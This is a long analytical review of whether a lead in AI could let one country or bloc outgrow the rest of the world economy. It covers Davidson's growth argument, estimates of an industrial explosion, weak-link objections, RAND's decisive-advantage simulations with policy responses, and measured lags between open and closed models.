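The larger bloc's share passes 99% two months later. Two months after that, its output becomes infinite in the equation, though real growth would reach physical limits first.

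Davidson's argument holds even if growth stays finite. The smaller bloc follows the same growth path as the larger one, about 17 years behind. Davidson calculates that at today's 3% growth, an economy 50% larger than its rival is about 14 years ahead. If output eventually doubles every two years, a 14-year lead equals seven doublings, which makes the leader's economy 128 times as large as its rival's.

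The gap closes again if both blocs reach the same physical limit to growth. If that limit were an output of 6,000, the larger bloc would reach it in year 33 and the smaller one less than 17 years later. The larger bloc would have to make its lead permanent in the years between.

### Trade and foreign suppliers

Countries that trade draw on one another's output, so Davidson thinks the relevant size is that of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading, the countries that produce the rest could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A leader therefore needs more than half of world output, by itself or with partners. It could then stop trading with outsiders without falling behind, so it could refuse any deal that would end its lead.

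Davidson finds it plausible that one country could reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1% to 8%. If AI raised American output eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would produce about 70% of world output, and the same rise would give China two thirds. Britain is a weak precedent because it started from a tiny share, took four centuries and never came near half of world output.

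By Davidson's figures, the United States and its allies (the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia) already produce about 50.5% of world output. But in the equation, a majority that thin outgrows the rest only because growth accelerates without limit. At 3% growth, that bloc is about eight months ahead of the rest of the world. To reach a 99% share, it would have to double its output about every five weeks. A bloc that starts with 60% would have to double its output only about every two years.

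No country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, require many steps in different countries, including machines from the Dutch company ASML that nobody could quickly replace. Davidson considers a scenario in which a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. A leader that produced more than half of world output would still do so, and an economy that doubles every year or every week would soon make up the loss. Davidson finds it more plausible that the leader would withdraw from trade gradually.

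This reply assumes that both sides lose about the same share of their output. If the leader's output fell by two thirds, from 60 to 20, and the rest of the world's fell by half, from 40 to 20, the leader would no longer have a majority. A country whose lead in AI depends on foreign chips or chipmaking machines could easily lose more than the rest of the world.

### Copying the leader

Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection. Copying a technology is easier than inventing it, which helped Japan and China grow faster than the United States for much of the 20th century. The Chinese developer DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. OpenAI announced its o1 model with a graph showing that the model did better when it computed for longer, and this alone made similar systems much easier to build. Rivals can also train their own AI on the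 outputs of any model they can buy access to, and take apart any robot or chip they can get.

If the United States led in AI, its companies would have strong reasons to help other countries grow. AI can supply a great deal of thinking, but most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are outside the United States. An American company could use its AI to show workers at a German company how to build better robots, and both companies would profit. The robots would then be in Germany, where they would build the next generation. If several AI companies competed for the German company's business, the German company might keep most of the profit. To prevent this, the American government would have to ban sales that make Americans richer, and Chinese AI companies might take the customers.

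Davidson concludes that a leader could probably outgrow the world, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop diffusion. He thinks the most likely such effort is the United States and its allies extending their export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in the leading country might also attempt it. RAND has since built a formal model of when an early lead lasts and when diffusion erodes it.

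Kokotajlo disagreed that stopping diffusion would take much effort, because people spy, take products apart and copy them at human speed. If the leader's AI systems are making progress at 100 times the normal pace, a rival whose engineers need a year to copy a product will have fallen a century behind by the time they finish. He also expected leaks to become rare once AI systems did the secret work and no human employees knew the details. He thought even a country as small as Israel could outgrow the world if its software intelligence explosion began six months before anyone else's and nobody attacked or blockaded it. He accepted that this wouldn't work against a rival with more than ten times as much computing power, which would catch up too fast.

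Davidson answered that the other countries would have powerful AI too, and that it should speed up copying at least as much as inventing, because a copier starts with clues that the inventor didn't have. Kokotajlo replied that the copier's AI would be far worse, and Davidson's rough figures support him. Davidson estimated that at the pace of *AI 2027*, a six-month lead is worth about six orders of magnitude of effective compute. He compared this to having 1,000 times as many researchers, who also think four times as fast and are much smarter. He granted that a country relying on AI six months behind might well copy too slowly.

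But the software explosion has to end eventually, and then the followers' AI would catch up. If the leader still needed years to build its robots and factories, its rivals would have time to copy them. Suppliers such as ASML could also refuse the leader's terms, wait six months and work with the leader's rival.

The disagreement therefore depends largely on how much the leader can build before its lead in AI runs out. Kokotajlo expected growth in software and industry to overlap, so that within those six months the leader would control more than half of the production that matters for further growth. Davidson agreed that this would be enough, but doubted that anyone could know whether factories and machines would be doubling in under three months by then. He also thought it plausible but unlikely that a single company could outgrow the rest of the world.

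### Keeping the lead

Potential partners might be afraid to form a trading bloc. If 51 people who each own a hundredth of the world economy can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the other 25. Anyone who expects to be among those 25 has a reason not to join.

The replies Davidson finds most convincing are that a government can stop part of its own country from breaking away, and that allies who share an ideology such as democracy may trust one another not to split. He also suggests that countries might use AI to make commitments they can't later break, or might accept the risk, as people who stage coups do. The objection still has force against the alliance with 50.5% of world output, because that alliance would lose its majority if Australia alone, with about 1.5%, left.

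A leader could make a temporary advantage permanent by claiming resources that nobody owns yet, especially in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured the rest could in principle produce a billion times as much, given enough raw materials. If each country claimed space resources in proportion to its economy, one with 60% of world output would take 60% of them and be no further ahead than before. But a country that briefly reached 90% could claim 90% of the solar system's resources and keep them after its rivals caught up in technology. Its lead would then last even in the example where both blocs eventually reach the same cap.

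Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could take nearly everything. Getting there first might give it a large advantage, but its rivals would have strong reason to resist if they expected the claim to leave them powerless.

### How fast factories could multiply

All of this assumes that growth will accelerate dramatically, which Davidson acknowledges most economists don't expect. One reason to take the idea seriously is that growth has accelerated before. Hanson's *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, published on Overcoming Bias, divides human history into three periods of exponential growth. The economy doubled about every 250,000 years under foraging, every thousand years under farming, and every 15 years under industry. Three periods are too few to predict a fourth, but they show that today's growth rate isn't a natural limit.

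In 2025 Davidson and his colleague Rose Hadshar described how the next acceleration, which they called an *industrial explosion*, might happen. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation between Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill, divides it into three phases. AI first directs human workers, then robots and factories reproduce without human labour, and finally machines build things with atomic precision. Davidson estimated that soon after AGI, physical capital (machines, buildings and other equipment) would double in about a year. The conversation also covers the argument that it could eventually double every week.

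*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives the most detailed support for the one-year figure. Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, used the American government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from every other, and companion tables that list the machines and buildings each industry holds. From these he calculated how fast the economy would grow if robots did all the work and it used its output to build more of everything it needs, including robots.

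He found that output would double roughly every year, even with the production methods of 2017 and no new inventions. The present economy grows much more slowly because extra factories are useless without extra workers. People also consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. If an automated economy reinvested only half its output, it would still double every 20 months. With construction delays included, the doubling time is well under two years, and giving up fossil fuels brings it closer to two years. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks.

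Growth would be slower at the start, because few of the necessary robots and machine tools exist. In Binder's simulation of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and two more to double again. Robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions a year over a similar period.

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) studied that early stage in more detail for Epoch AI. They estimated that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Production was doubling every six months, but the robots were mostly for research and marketing. Output of robotic arms, a mature product, was doubling only every eight years. In the most comparable past emergencies, sudden demand multiplied the annual growth factor by about 1.4 to 2.2. In the Second World War, for instance, the growth of American tank production rose from 2.6-fold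 a year to 4.5-fold a year.

The scarcest parts of humanoid robots are the precision gearboxes in their joints. The world's whole current supply would be enough for about 500,000 robots a year. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think annual production of 1.5 to 3 million by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million is plausible. Billions of people do physical work, so even 10 million robots a year would at first be a small addition to the workforce. The estimates assume that people run the factories, and leave out robots that build robots and any help from superintelligent AI. Within those limits, they suggest that the first stage takes years, much longer than the six-month lead that Kokotajlo and Davidson discussed.

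The country that leads in AI may also be slower to build factories than a rival. A new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China if funding is not a constraint, and usually two years or more in the West. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states could lose the race to AGI but still come out ahead in industrial growth.

Binder's calculation also gives only limited support to the outgrowing argument. With fixed technology, his automated economy grows at a constant exponential rate, so a larger economy doesn't pull away from a smaller one. A two-year head start gives the leader four times its rival's production, as he points out, but the ratio stays at four once the rival has automated too. If the two countries started at the same size, the leader would need a head start of more than six years to reach 99% of their combined production. The leader would continue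 to pull away only if growth kept accelerating, which requires better technology. Binder expects that technology within a few doublings, but his tables can't show how much difference it would make.

### Tasks that stay slow

Many economists doubt that growth would accelerate so much, because slow tasks hold back fast ones. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call the slow tasks *weak links*. They calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and everything else stayed the same. Output would be multiplied by

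(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ)),

where s is the share of the economy's costs that goes to the automated tasks and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. They assume that cognitive work accounts for a third of the economy and that σ is 0.3. Infinite productivity at all cognitive work then raises output by less than a fifth.

The result depends heavily on σ. Output grows by a factor of 1.5 if σ is 0.5, 2.25 if it is about two thirds (the value in Davidson's Full Takeoff Model), and more than 3 if it is 0.75. The calculation also leaves out the people who used to do cognitive work and could now help with the remaining tasks.

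In Jones and Tonetti's full model, workers can move, and automation speeds up research, which leads to further automation. They run it with two sets of historical data. In the first, AI continues the general pattern of American business since 1950, in which machines improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at their respective tasks. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they did in the computer industry. Growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

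If two countries both follow the first path and one starts with an income 50% larger than the other's, its income would be at most about two thirds larger by 2075, because growth would have accelerated so little. On the second path with full automation, the leader could pull away a few decades from now, as it does in Davidson's equation.

The historical data are less reliable than the model built on them. To measure how fast automation had progressed, Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the tasks in each industry and estimate how far each had been automated at different dates, a measurement they call "heroic". If the true rate was half of ChatGPT's estimate, their lower bound for machines' advantage over people in American business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The forecasts are also preliminary. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) discusses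 a draft in which the fastest scenario reaches 13% growth by 2040. The blogger expects automation to come sooner than Jones assumes, and therefore expects growth of at least 30% by then.

In the model, weak links permanently stop an explosion in growth only if people can never automate them. If people must always do even 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve, set at 0.5% a year. Weak links that can be automated mainly delay the explosion. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth speeds up only after the vast majority of weak links are gone. He adds that the dangers could come sooner than the benefits, since an AI that is superhuman only at software could already help someone hack the financial system.

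People who expect faster growth think the model leaves out what is new about AI. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that each new idea in the model improves machines across all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real companies would aim their research at the tasks holding them back. The model also has no separate stock of digital workers that a country could expand through investment, and no way for AI to improve itself faster than it improves everything else. Coey concedes that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

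Binder also replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, moving all workers to that task would let production grow 20-fold before workers ran short. In addition, he measures physical output instead of the money value of everything people buy. Childcare and live music may stay slow and become expensive, but they don't limit how many drones or power stations a country can build.

His second reply matters here because a country could gain enormous industrial power while its official growth figures looked modest. But some of the weak links are in industry itself. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that people will probably keep doing for decades include running a kindergarten classroom and rewiring an old building. Relying on people to run kindergartens wouldn't slow an industrial explosion, but relying on them for tasks like rewiring could. Binder's one-year doubling time depends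 on his assumption that AGI can operate robots well enough to do all such work, including what electricians and other skilled manual workers do now.

### The White House paper on national divergence

In January 2026 the US government's Council of Economic Advisers published *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, which considers whether AI could cause a second Great Divergence, the first being the period when industrialising countries pulled away from everyone else. The Council notes that private investment in AI between 2013 and 2024 exceeded $470 billion in the United States, against roughly $50 billion in the European Union. The EU's share of world output had already fallen from 27% in 1980 to 14% in 2025.

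The Council collected forecasts of how much AI will raise output, mostly over about ten years. They range from around 1% to 45%. Even if American output rose by 45% and no other country gained anything, the American share of world output would rise from a quarter to about a third, well short of the majority that Davidson's argument requires.

A separate RAND model of growth from 2025 to 2045 gives a larger effect, suggesting that embracing AI agents could add 3.8 percentage points to an economy's annual growth. If only the United States got this boost, its share of world output would reach about 41% after twenty years.

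Nearly all the forecasts that the Council of Economic Advisers collected assume that AI can replace only part of human labour, and the Council's own analysis excludes AGI. It does cite a 2001 paper by Hanson in which AI that can do every human task makes the economy grow by 45% a year. If only the United States grew that fast and the rest of the world grew at 3%, the American share of world output would pass 50% in just over three years and 99% in about 17. The United States would have to keep AGI largely to itself throughout, but the Council describes an American policy of seeking global dominance by exporting technology.

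## RAND's model of decisive economic advantage

An early lead lasts only if the leader can build on it faster than its rivals can copy it. Sytsma (2026) modeled this competition mathematically in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for RAND, and ran 4,000 simulations of it.

Decisive economic advantage depends on whether the gap between the leader and its rival is growing or shrinking, regardless of its current size. A leader that is only 10% richer than its rival can have it, while one that is ten times as rich doesn't if the rival is catching up. The concept covers only income, and Sytsma leaves open whether such a gap would bring military or political dominance.

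### Two blocs and three gaps

The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, which can be single countries or alliances. Each makes one all-purpose good from capital and labour, and AI can do any work that people can. The model follows three gaps between the blocs:

- **Technology (Δx):** how much each worker, human or AI, produces.
- **Deployment (Δz):** how much labour the economy has per person, counting AI workers.
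- **Hardware (Δh):** the chips, data centres and electricity available to run AI.

Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's. A gap of 0 means the blocs are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has 100 times as much. If capital adjusts quickly, the income gap is Δy = Δx + Δz. Adding gaps multiplies the advantages, so a leader with twice the technology and twice the deployment has four times the income. If capital builds up slowly, the same leader starts with about 2.6 times the follower's income, and the ratio rises toward four as capital accumulates.

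Three equations give the speed at which the gaps change:

change in Δx = φ + λx × Δx + β × (Δz or Δh, whichever is smaller)

change in Δz = ξ + ρ × Δx + λz × Δz − τ × (Δz − Δh, if positive)

change in Δh = ψ + μ × Δy + λh × Δh

| Parameter | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| λx | Whether a technology gap closes through copying (negative) or feeds on itself (positive) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
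| λz | How fast the follower catches up in deployment | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How fast the follower catches up in hardware | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much a bloc improves its technology by using AI widely | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology increases the use of AI | 0 to 1 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | How much extra income goes into extra hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
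| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 each |

In RAND's model, higher income helps the leader only by letting it buy more hardware, whereas in Davidson's growth argument, an economy grows faster simply because it is larger.

Some of the ranges are based on data. The range for λz comes from smartphone adoption, which took four years to rise from 10% to 50%. The range for λh reflects how long it takes to build chip factories and data centres. The lowest value of μ corresponds to spending about 0.3% of national income on AI infrastructure, roughly the present level, and the highest to spending 10%, the level of a wartime mobilisation. There is no precedent for β or ρ, so Sytsma let each take any value from 0 to 1.

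### Three ways for the gap to widen

The head start eventually fades. Whether the gap then widens depends on the other parameters, and there are three ways it can.

The simplest feedback is self-improving technology, where λx is positive because better AI helps the leader build better AI. At a λx of 0.1, with no other feedback, the technology gap, measured in logarithms, doubles every seven years. A twofold lead becomes fourfold after seven years, 16-fold after 14 and 256-fold after 21. Given the ranges in the table, any positive λx keeps the blocs diverging. If λx is −0.14, copying halves the gap every five years, and the leader needs another feedback to stay ahead.

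One such feedback is the *deployment flywheel*. A bloc that uses AI widely learns how to improve it, and better AI finds more uses. If hardware is plentiful, this outpaces catch-up when

βρ > λx × λz.

The left side is the strength of the loop, and the right side is the product of the follower's two catch-up rates. Both rates are negative when the follower is catching up, so their product is positive.

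The flywheel needs hardware to run on. Once the leader wants to deploy more AI than its chips and power stations can support, it has to buy more, and a richer leader can buy more than its rival. The extra hardware allows wider use, which improves the technology and raises income again. This *hardware reinvestment* loop keeps the gap widening, when capital adjusts quickly, if

βμ > λx × (λh + μ).

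A hardware shortage slows the leader's deployment, but it can also protect the leader's position if the follower is too poor to build as much hardware.

### The "stable gap" example

Sytsma illustrates the model with several invented cases. In the "stable gap" case, the follower catches up at the same moderate rate in all three respects (λx, λz and λh are all −0.15), β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05.

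The flywheel condition holds easily, since its left side is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 and its right side is 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225. If hardware never ran short, the gaps, measured in logarithms, would double about every five years.

But better technology makes the leader want to deploy AI faster than it can add hardware, so hardware soon runs short and the other condition applies. Its left side is now 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 and its right side is −0.15 × (−0.15 + 0.05) = 0.015, so the condition fails and the gap begins to close.

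The income gap closes extremely slowly. With these numbers, and once the gaps have settled into steady proportions, the logarithm of the income ratio takes about 32 years to halve. A leader twice as rich as its follower would still be almost 1.6 times as rich 20 years later. This counts as convergence in the model, but it is so slow that few people in the following country would notice much change.

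A small change in the parameters can also reverse the classification. If β and μ are both a fifth higher, the left side becomes 0.0144 and the right side 0.0135. The leader's advantage is now self-reinforcing, but the gap in log income would take about 190 years to double. How far a country is past the threshold matters much more than whether it has crossed it.

The report's flywheel example is well past that threshold. Catch-up is faster, at −0.2 for all three gaps, but β and ρ are both 0.9 and μ is 0.1. The hardware condition holds because 0.09 is greater than 0.02, so the gap keeps widening even after chips run short.

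### The 4,000 simulations

For the simulations, Sytsma drew each parameter independently and at random from its range, with every value equally likely. The head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months before it began to fade, and capital adjusted either quickly or slowly. Sytsma ran each of the eight combinations 500 times, with each run covering 20 years.

The main benchmark was a 100-fold income gap. To open that gap from equal incomes in 20 years, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. If the leader then spent 10% of its income on hardware, the follower would need ten years of its entire income to match one year of that spending.

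| Head start | Capital | Gap closes | Gap widens but stays under 100-fold | Gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | Fast | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
| 6 months | Slow | 22.2% | 33.0% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | Fast | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 12 months | Slow | 20.0% | 34.4% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
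| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

The gap closes in about 20% of runs in every row, because the conditions for a widening gap don't depend on the length of the head start. The small differences between rows are about what chance would produce in samples of 500.

A longer head start makes a 100-fold gap more likely, partly because it directly creates much of the gap. An average draw adds 0.5 a year to both the technology gap and the deployment gap. With fast capital and before any feedback or catch-up, a three-month head start makes the leader 28% richer, and a 24-month head start makes it more than seven times as rich. With the most favourable draw, a 24-month head start makes the leader 55 times as rich.

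The leader reached a 100-fold gap in 2,024 of the 4,000 runs, and technology was self-improving in 1,942 of those, or 96%. Hardware reinvestment was responsible for 80 of the others and the deployment flywheel for two. According to Sytsma's plain-language summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the median time to a 100-fold gap was about ten years with self-improving technology and 14.5 years without it. The fastest runs took about three years.

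The flywheel condition is easy to meet. Within the chosen ranges, βρ averages 0.25, while λx × λz cannot exceed 0.11 when both are negative. The flywheel rarely produces a 100-fold gap on its own because the leader almost always runs short of hardware first and must then rely on reinvestment to widen the gap. The two sides of the hardware condition are almost equal at the midpoints of the ranges (0.026 against 0.028), which helps explain why the gap closes in roughly half of the runs without self-improving technology.

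In more than a quarter of all runs, the gap was widening but never reached 100-fold. Sytsma reports that the leader's income in these runs averaged 1.3 times the follower's after 20 years. That looks too low given the head starts in many runs. If 1.3 is instead the difference in the natural logarithms of their incomes, the leader's income would be 3.7 times the follower's. Either way, a large share of the "decisive" advantages were modest after two decades.

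### Why the shares are not probabilities

The share of runs that reach a 100-fold gap, 40% to 60%, depends mainly on how wide a range Sytsma set for λx, though the summary cites it as evidence that "decisive dynamics do not require exceptional assumptions". The range is −0.30 to 0.50, which makes λx positive, and technology therefore self-improving, in 62.5% of runs. The gap widens in every one of those runs.

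With that proportion, about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs would have had self-improving technology. About 78% of those (1,942) reached a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5% (82) of the remaining 1,500. If technology had been self-improving in a fifth of the runs, and the model had otherwise behaved the same, about 20% of all runs would have reached that gap. If it had been self-improving in nine tenths, about 70% would have. The model provides no evidence about which proportion is right, because whether technology is self-improving is one of its inputs.

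The top of the range comes from a short calculation. It begins with Eth and Davidson's estimate that software efficiency doubles every six months, which is growth of 1.4 a year in logarithms. Sytsma supposes that automating AI research makes this m times as fast, that a fraction s of software progress matters for the economy's technology, and that a fraction θ of the speed-up stays with the leader after rivals have copied the rest:

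upper limit of λx = θ × s × (m − 1) × 1.4.

With m = 4, s = 1/2 and θ = 1/4, the result is 0.53, which the report rounds down to 0.5. Eth and Davidson's range for the speed-up, three to six times, would give results from 0.35 to 0.88.

The quarter is an assumption. If rivals copied enough to leave the leader a tenth of the speed-up, the limit would be 0.21, and technology would be self-improving in 41% of runs instead of 62.5%.

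To justify using one half, Sytsma cites Hernandez and Brown (2020), *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, for the claim that better algorithms account for 40% to 60% of progress at the frontier. The paper contains no such figure. Hernandez and Brown estimate that between 2012 and 2018 the computation used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold, while algorithms became 25 times as efficient. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms contributed about a fifth of the combined gain. Using a fifth instead of a half would also lower the limit to about 0.21.

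Hernandez and Brown thought 25-fold was probably an underestimate, since it came from image recognition and left out the algorithms that made new abilities possible. A half may therefore be reasonable. Davidson and Houlden use the same even split in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, but they assume it rather than measure it, so their paper doesn't confirm the figure.

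The calculation also doesn't match the equation that uses its result. If the leader's software improves steadily but faster than the follower's, its lead grows by the same factor every year, about 1.7 at a rate of 0.53. The model should represent this growth as a constant, like φ. Because λx multiplies the existing gap, it makes the yearly factor increase over time. The two treatments agree only when the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good as the follower's.

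Beyond that point the difference becomes enormous. At a λx of 0.5, a twofold lead becomes fourfold in 17 months and 16-fold in under three years. After 20 years the ratio would have more than 6,000 digits. Eth and Davidson expect a software explosion to run into physical limits, but the model keeps λx constant for all 20 years. This sustained growth probably explains why the choice of benchmark hardly affects the results. Lowering it from 100-fold to 50-fold adds only about one percentage point, since most runs that reach 50-fold soon pass 100-fold.

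The summary describes the results as "structural dynamics rather than calibrated forecasts". They are more useful for comparing the three routes than for forecasting, though how the routes rank depends on the ranges used.

### Trying to stop the leader

Sytsma next took the runs that reached a 100-fold gap, paused each one when the leader was five times as rich as the follower, and introduced a response by the follower that lasted for the rest of the 20 years. *Full-stack denial* represents restricting the leader's access to advanced chips and the supplies it needs to build more capacity. It slows the leader's research, weakens its learning from deployment and makes hardware scarcer. *Ecosystem containment* represents measures such as technical standards and purchasing rules that keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets.

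| Response | Prevents 100-fold gap, self-improving technology | Prevents 100-fold gap, other runs | Average delay if it fails, self-improving technology | Average delay if it fails, other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% | 0.4 years | 2.6 years |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% | 0.9 years | 4.9 years |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% | 1.3 years | 6.9 years |
| Weak containment | 0.3% | 9.6% | 0.0 years | 0.4 years |
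| Medium containment | 0.6% | 14.5% | 0.0 years | 0.8 years |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% | 0.1 years | 1.3 years |

Strong denial almost always works when the leader's advantage comes from hardware and deployment, though only about 80 runs fall into that group. It cuts several links in the loop at once, which is often enough for rivals to catch up through the ordinary process. When technology improves itself, most of the measures act on parts of the economy other than research, so the leader's research keeps accelerating even if the leader has trouble using the results.

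The low success rates against self-improving technology also depend on the policies' assumed strength. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, so it can turn self-improvement off only in runs where λx was below 0.06. Those runs make up 12% of the self-improving draws, close to the 11.5% of cases in which the policy worked. Medium and weak denial lower λx by 0.04 and 0.02, which would turn self-improvement off in 8% and 4% of draws. They worked in 6.2% and 3.0% of cases. A policy that slowed the leader's research twice as much would presumably have done much better, but nobody knows how much real controls would slow it.

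Denial works better when the follower starts earlier. Against self-improving technology, strong denial prevents a 100-fold gap about 25% of the time if it starts while the gap is still small. Sytsma concludes that timing may matter more than strength. The evidence from the self-improving runs supports this conclusion better than the evidence from the other runs. In those other runs, strong denial works about equally well from any of the earlier starting points, and when started at a fivefold gap it succeeds three times as often as weak denial.

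These results also fit poorly with the definition of decisive economic advantage, which requires that no policy available to the follower could restore the balance. If strong denial is available to the follower, most advantages that rest on hardware and deployment do not meet that definition. In the simulations, any gap that widens on its own counts as decisive, which avoids the problem.

A follower probably couldn't carry out strong denial, because it would have to cut off the chip supply of a rival five times as rich. The model also leaves out any cost to the follower, retaliation, and third countries that might help either side. The simulations test what a country that has fallen behind could do to the leader, so they don't test today's best-known controls on AI chips, which are American and so come from a country that is ahead.

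### If people still matter

All these results assume that AI can fully replace human labour. A bloc's labour per person is 1 + ηa, where a is the number of AI workers per person and η is how much work each does compared with a human. Sytsma tries values of η from 1 to 16. An AI can work 168 hours a week instead of 40, which makes it 4.2 times as productive, and it might also be up to four times as efficient. None of the conditions for a widening gap contains η, so in this model AI that only matches people can produce a decisive advantage, just as AI that far surpasses them can.

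An appendix relaxes the assumption by letting human and AI labour replace each other imperfectly, with an elasticity of substitution σ. A 1% increase in AI labour then raises total effective labour by

(ηa)^ε / (1 + (ηa)^ε) per cent, where ε = (σ − 1) / σ.

While AI labour is scarce and people still do most of the work, this is well below 1%, so a lead in deployment has less effect on income. Sytsma argues that a decisive advantage remains possible because this weakening disappears as AI labour comes to dominate.

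That argument works only if σ is above 1. Suppose AI supplies 100 times as much labour as people do. If σ is 2, adding 10% more AI labour raises effective labour by about 9%. If σ is 0.5, it raises effective labour by only about 0.1%, because the work that needs people limits the total, as in Jones and Tonetti's economy with weak links. Adding AI workers would then soon stop making the leader much richer, and both the flywheel and hardware reinvestment would lose most of their effect on income. Self-improving technology could still widen the gap, since in this model better technology makes human workers more productive too. The appendix contains only algebra, and all 4,000 simulations keep the original assumption.

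### If catching up gets easier

The simulations also use a fixed catch-up rate for the follower. With λx at 0.1, the leader pulls away just as persistently whether its technology is 10% better than the follower's or 100 times as good. In reality, a follower that is far behind has more to copy and stronger reasons to do so.

Sytsma acknowledges in a footnote that fewer situations would lead to divergence if catch-up grew stronger as the gap widened. A gap that widens forever in the current model would then settle at a "very large, but finite" level.

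The final size of the technology gap depends on how quickly catch-up strengthens. Ignoring the other feedbacks, suppose that λx starts at 0.1 and falls by 0.02 for each unit of the gap, measured in natural logarithms. The gap then stops growing at 5, when the leader's technology is about 150 times as good as the follower's. If λx falls by 0.05 per unit instead, the gap stops at 2, when the leader's technology is about seven times as good. In both cases the leader's early advantage compounds as it does in the original model, so a follower would have trouble telling from the first few years which case it was in.

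## How large current leads are and how fast rivals catch up

Sytsma's simulations use an assumed rate at which followers catch up, and the other models also need an assumption about how long a lead lasts. Researchers can measure part of this by comparing the AI models that companies release and counting the chips that countries import, but they rarely see unreleased models.

### Gaps between released models

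Some developers publish their models' *weights*, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download and run the models. The best *open-weight* models are Chinese, while the best closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service, are American. The lag between open and closed models is therefore a rough guide to how far China trails the United States in AI.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates the lag from scores on an index that puts models of different dates on one scale. For each open model, he finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, only because 29 more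 days had passed. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

A lag calculated this way grows by a day every day and drops when the follower releases something better, so it depends on the date of measurement and on what counts as a release. Moonshot was already selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), and counting from that date gives a lag of 52 days. The lag measures only how old the follower's level of ability is. The best closed model scored 368 on 3 December, and nobody knows how long Moonshot will need to match that score.

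The choice of test can matter even more. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag by four to six months on tests whose questions are public and by eight to ten months on private ones. This is probably because developers can tune their models to public tests, deliberately or not, which would make followers look closer than they are.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects the group's own estimates. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the gap in hacking ability between leading open-weight models and the frontier had narrowed since 2025.

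| What the test measures | Period | Lag of the best open models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | October 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| General ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| General ability | December 2026 | 3 months | Raschka |
| Hacking | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months | AISI |
| Hacking | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
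| Reasoning about furniture assembly | September 2026 | 7 months | Epoch AI |

By these figures, open models are further behind in hacking than in general ability. A test of one Chinese model, GLM-5.2, by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) suggests the opposite. GLM-5.2 was about as good overall as an American model from December 2025 and about as good at hacking as one from February 2026, though still significantly worse at hacking than the strongest closed American models. How the lag differs between fields may therefore depend on who designs the test.

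Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts American laboratories six to nine months ahead of China's, a larger lead than Raschka's estimate of three months. Nationality explains only part of how far a company trails the frontier. American export controls don't restrict Amazon's chip purchases, yet its best open model is twice as far behind the frontier as Moonshot's.

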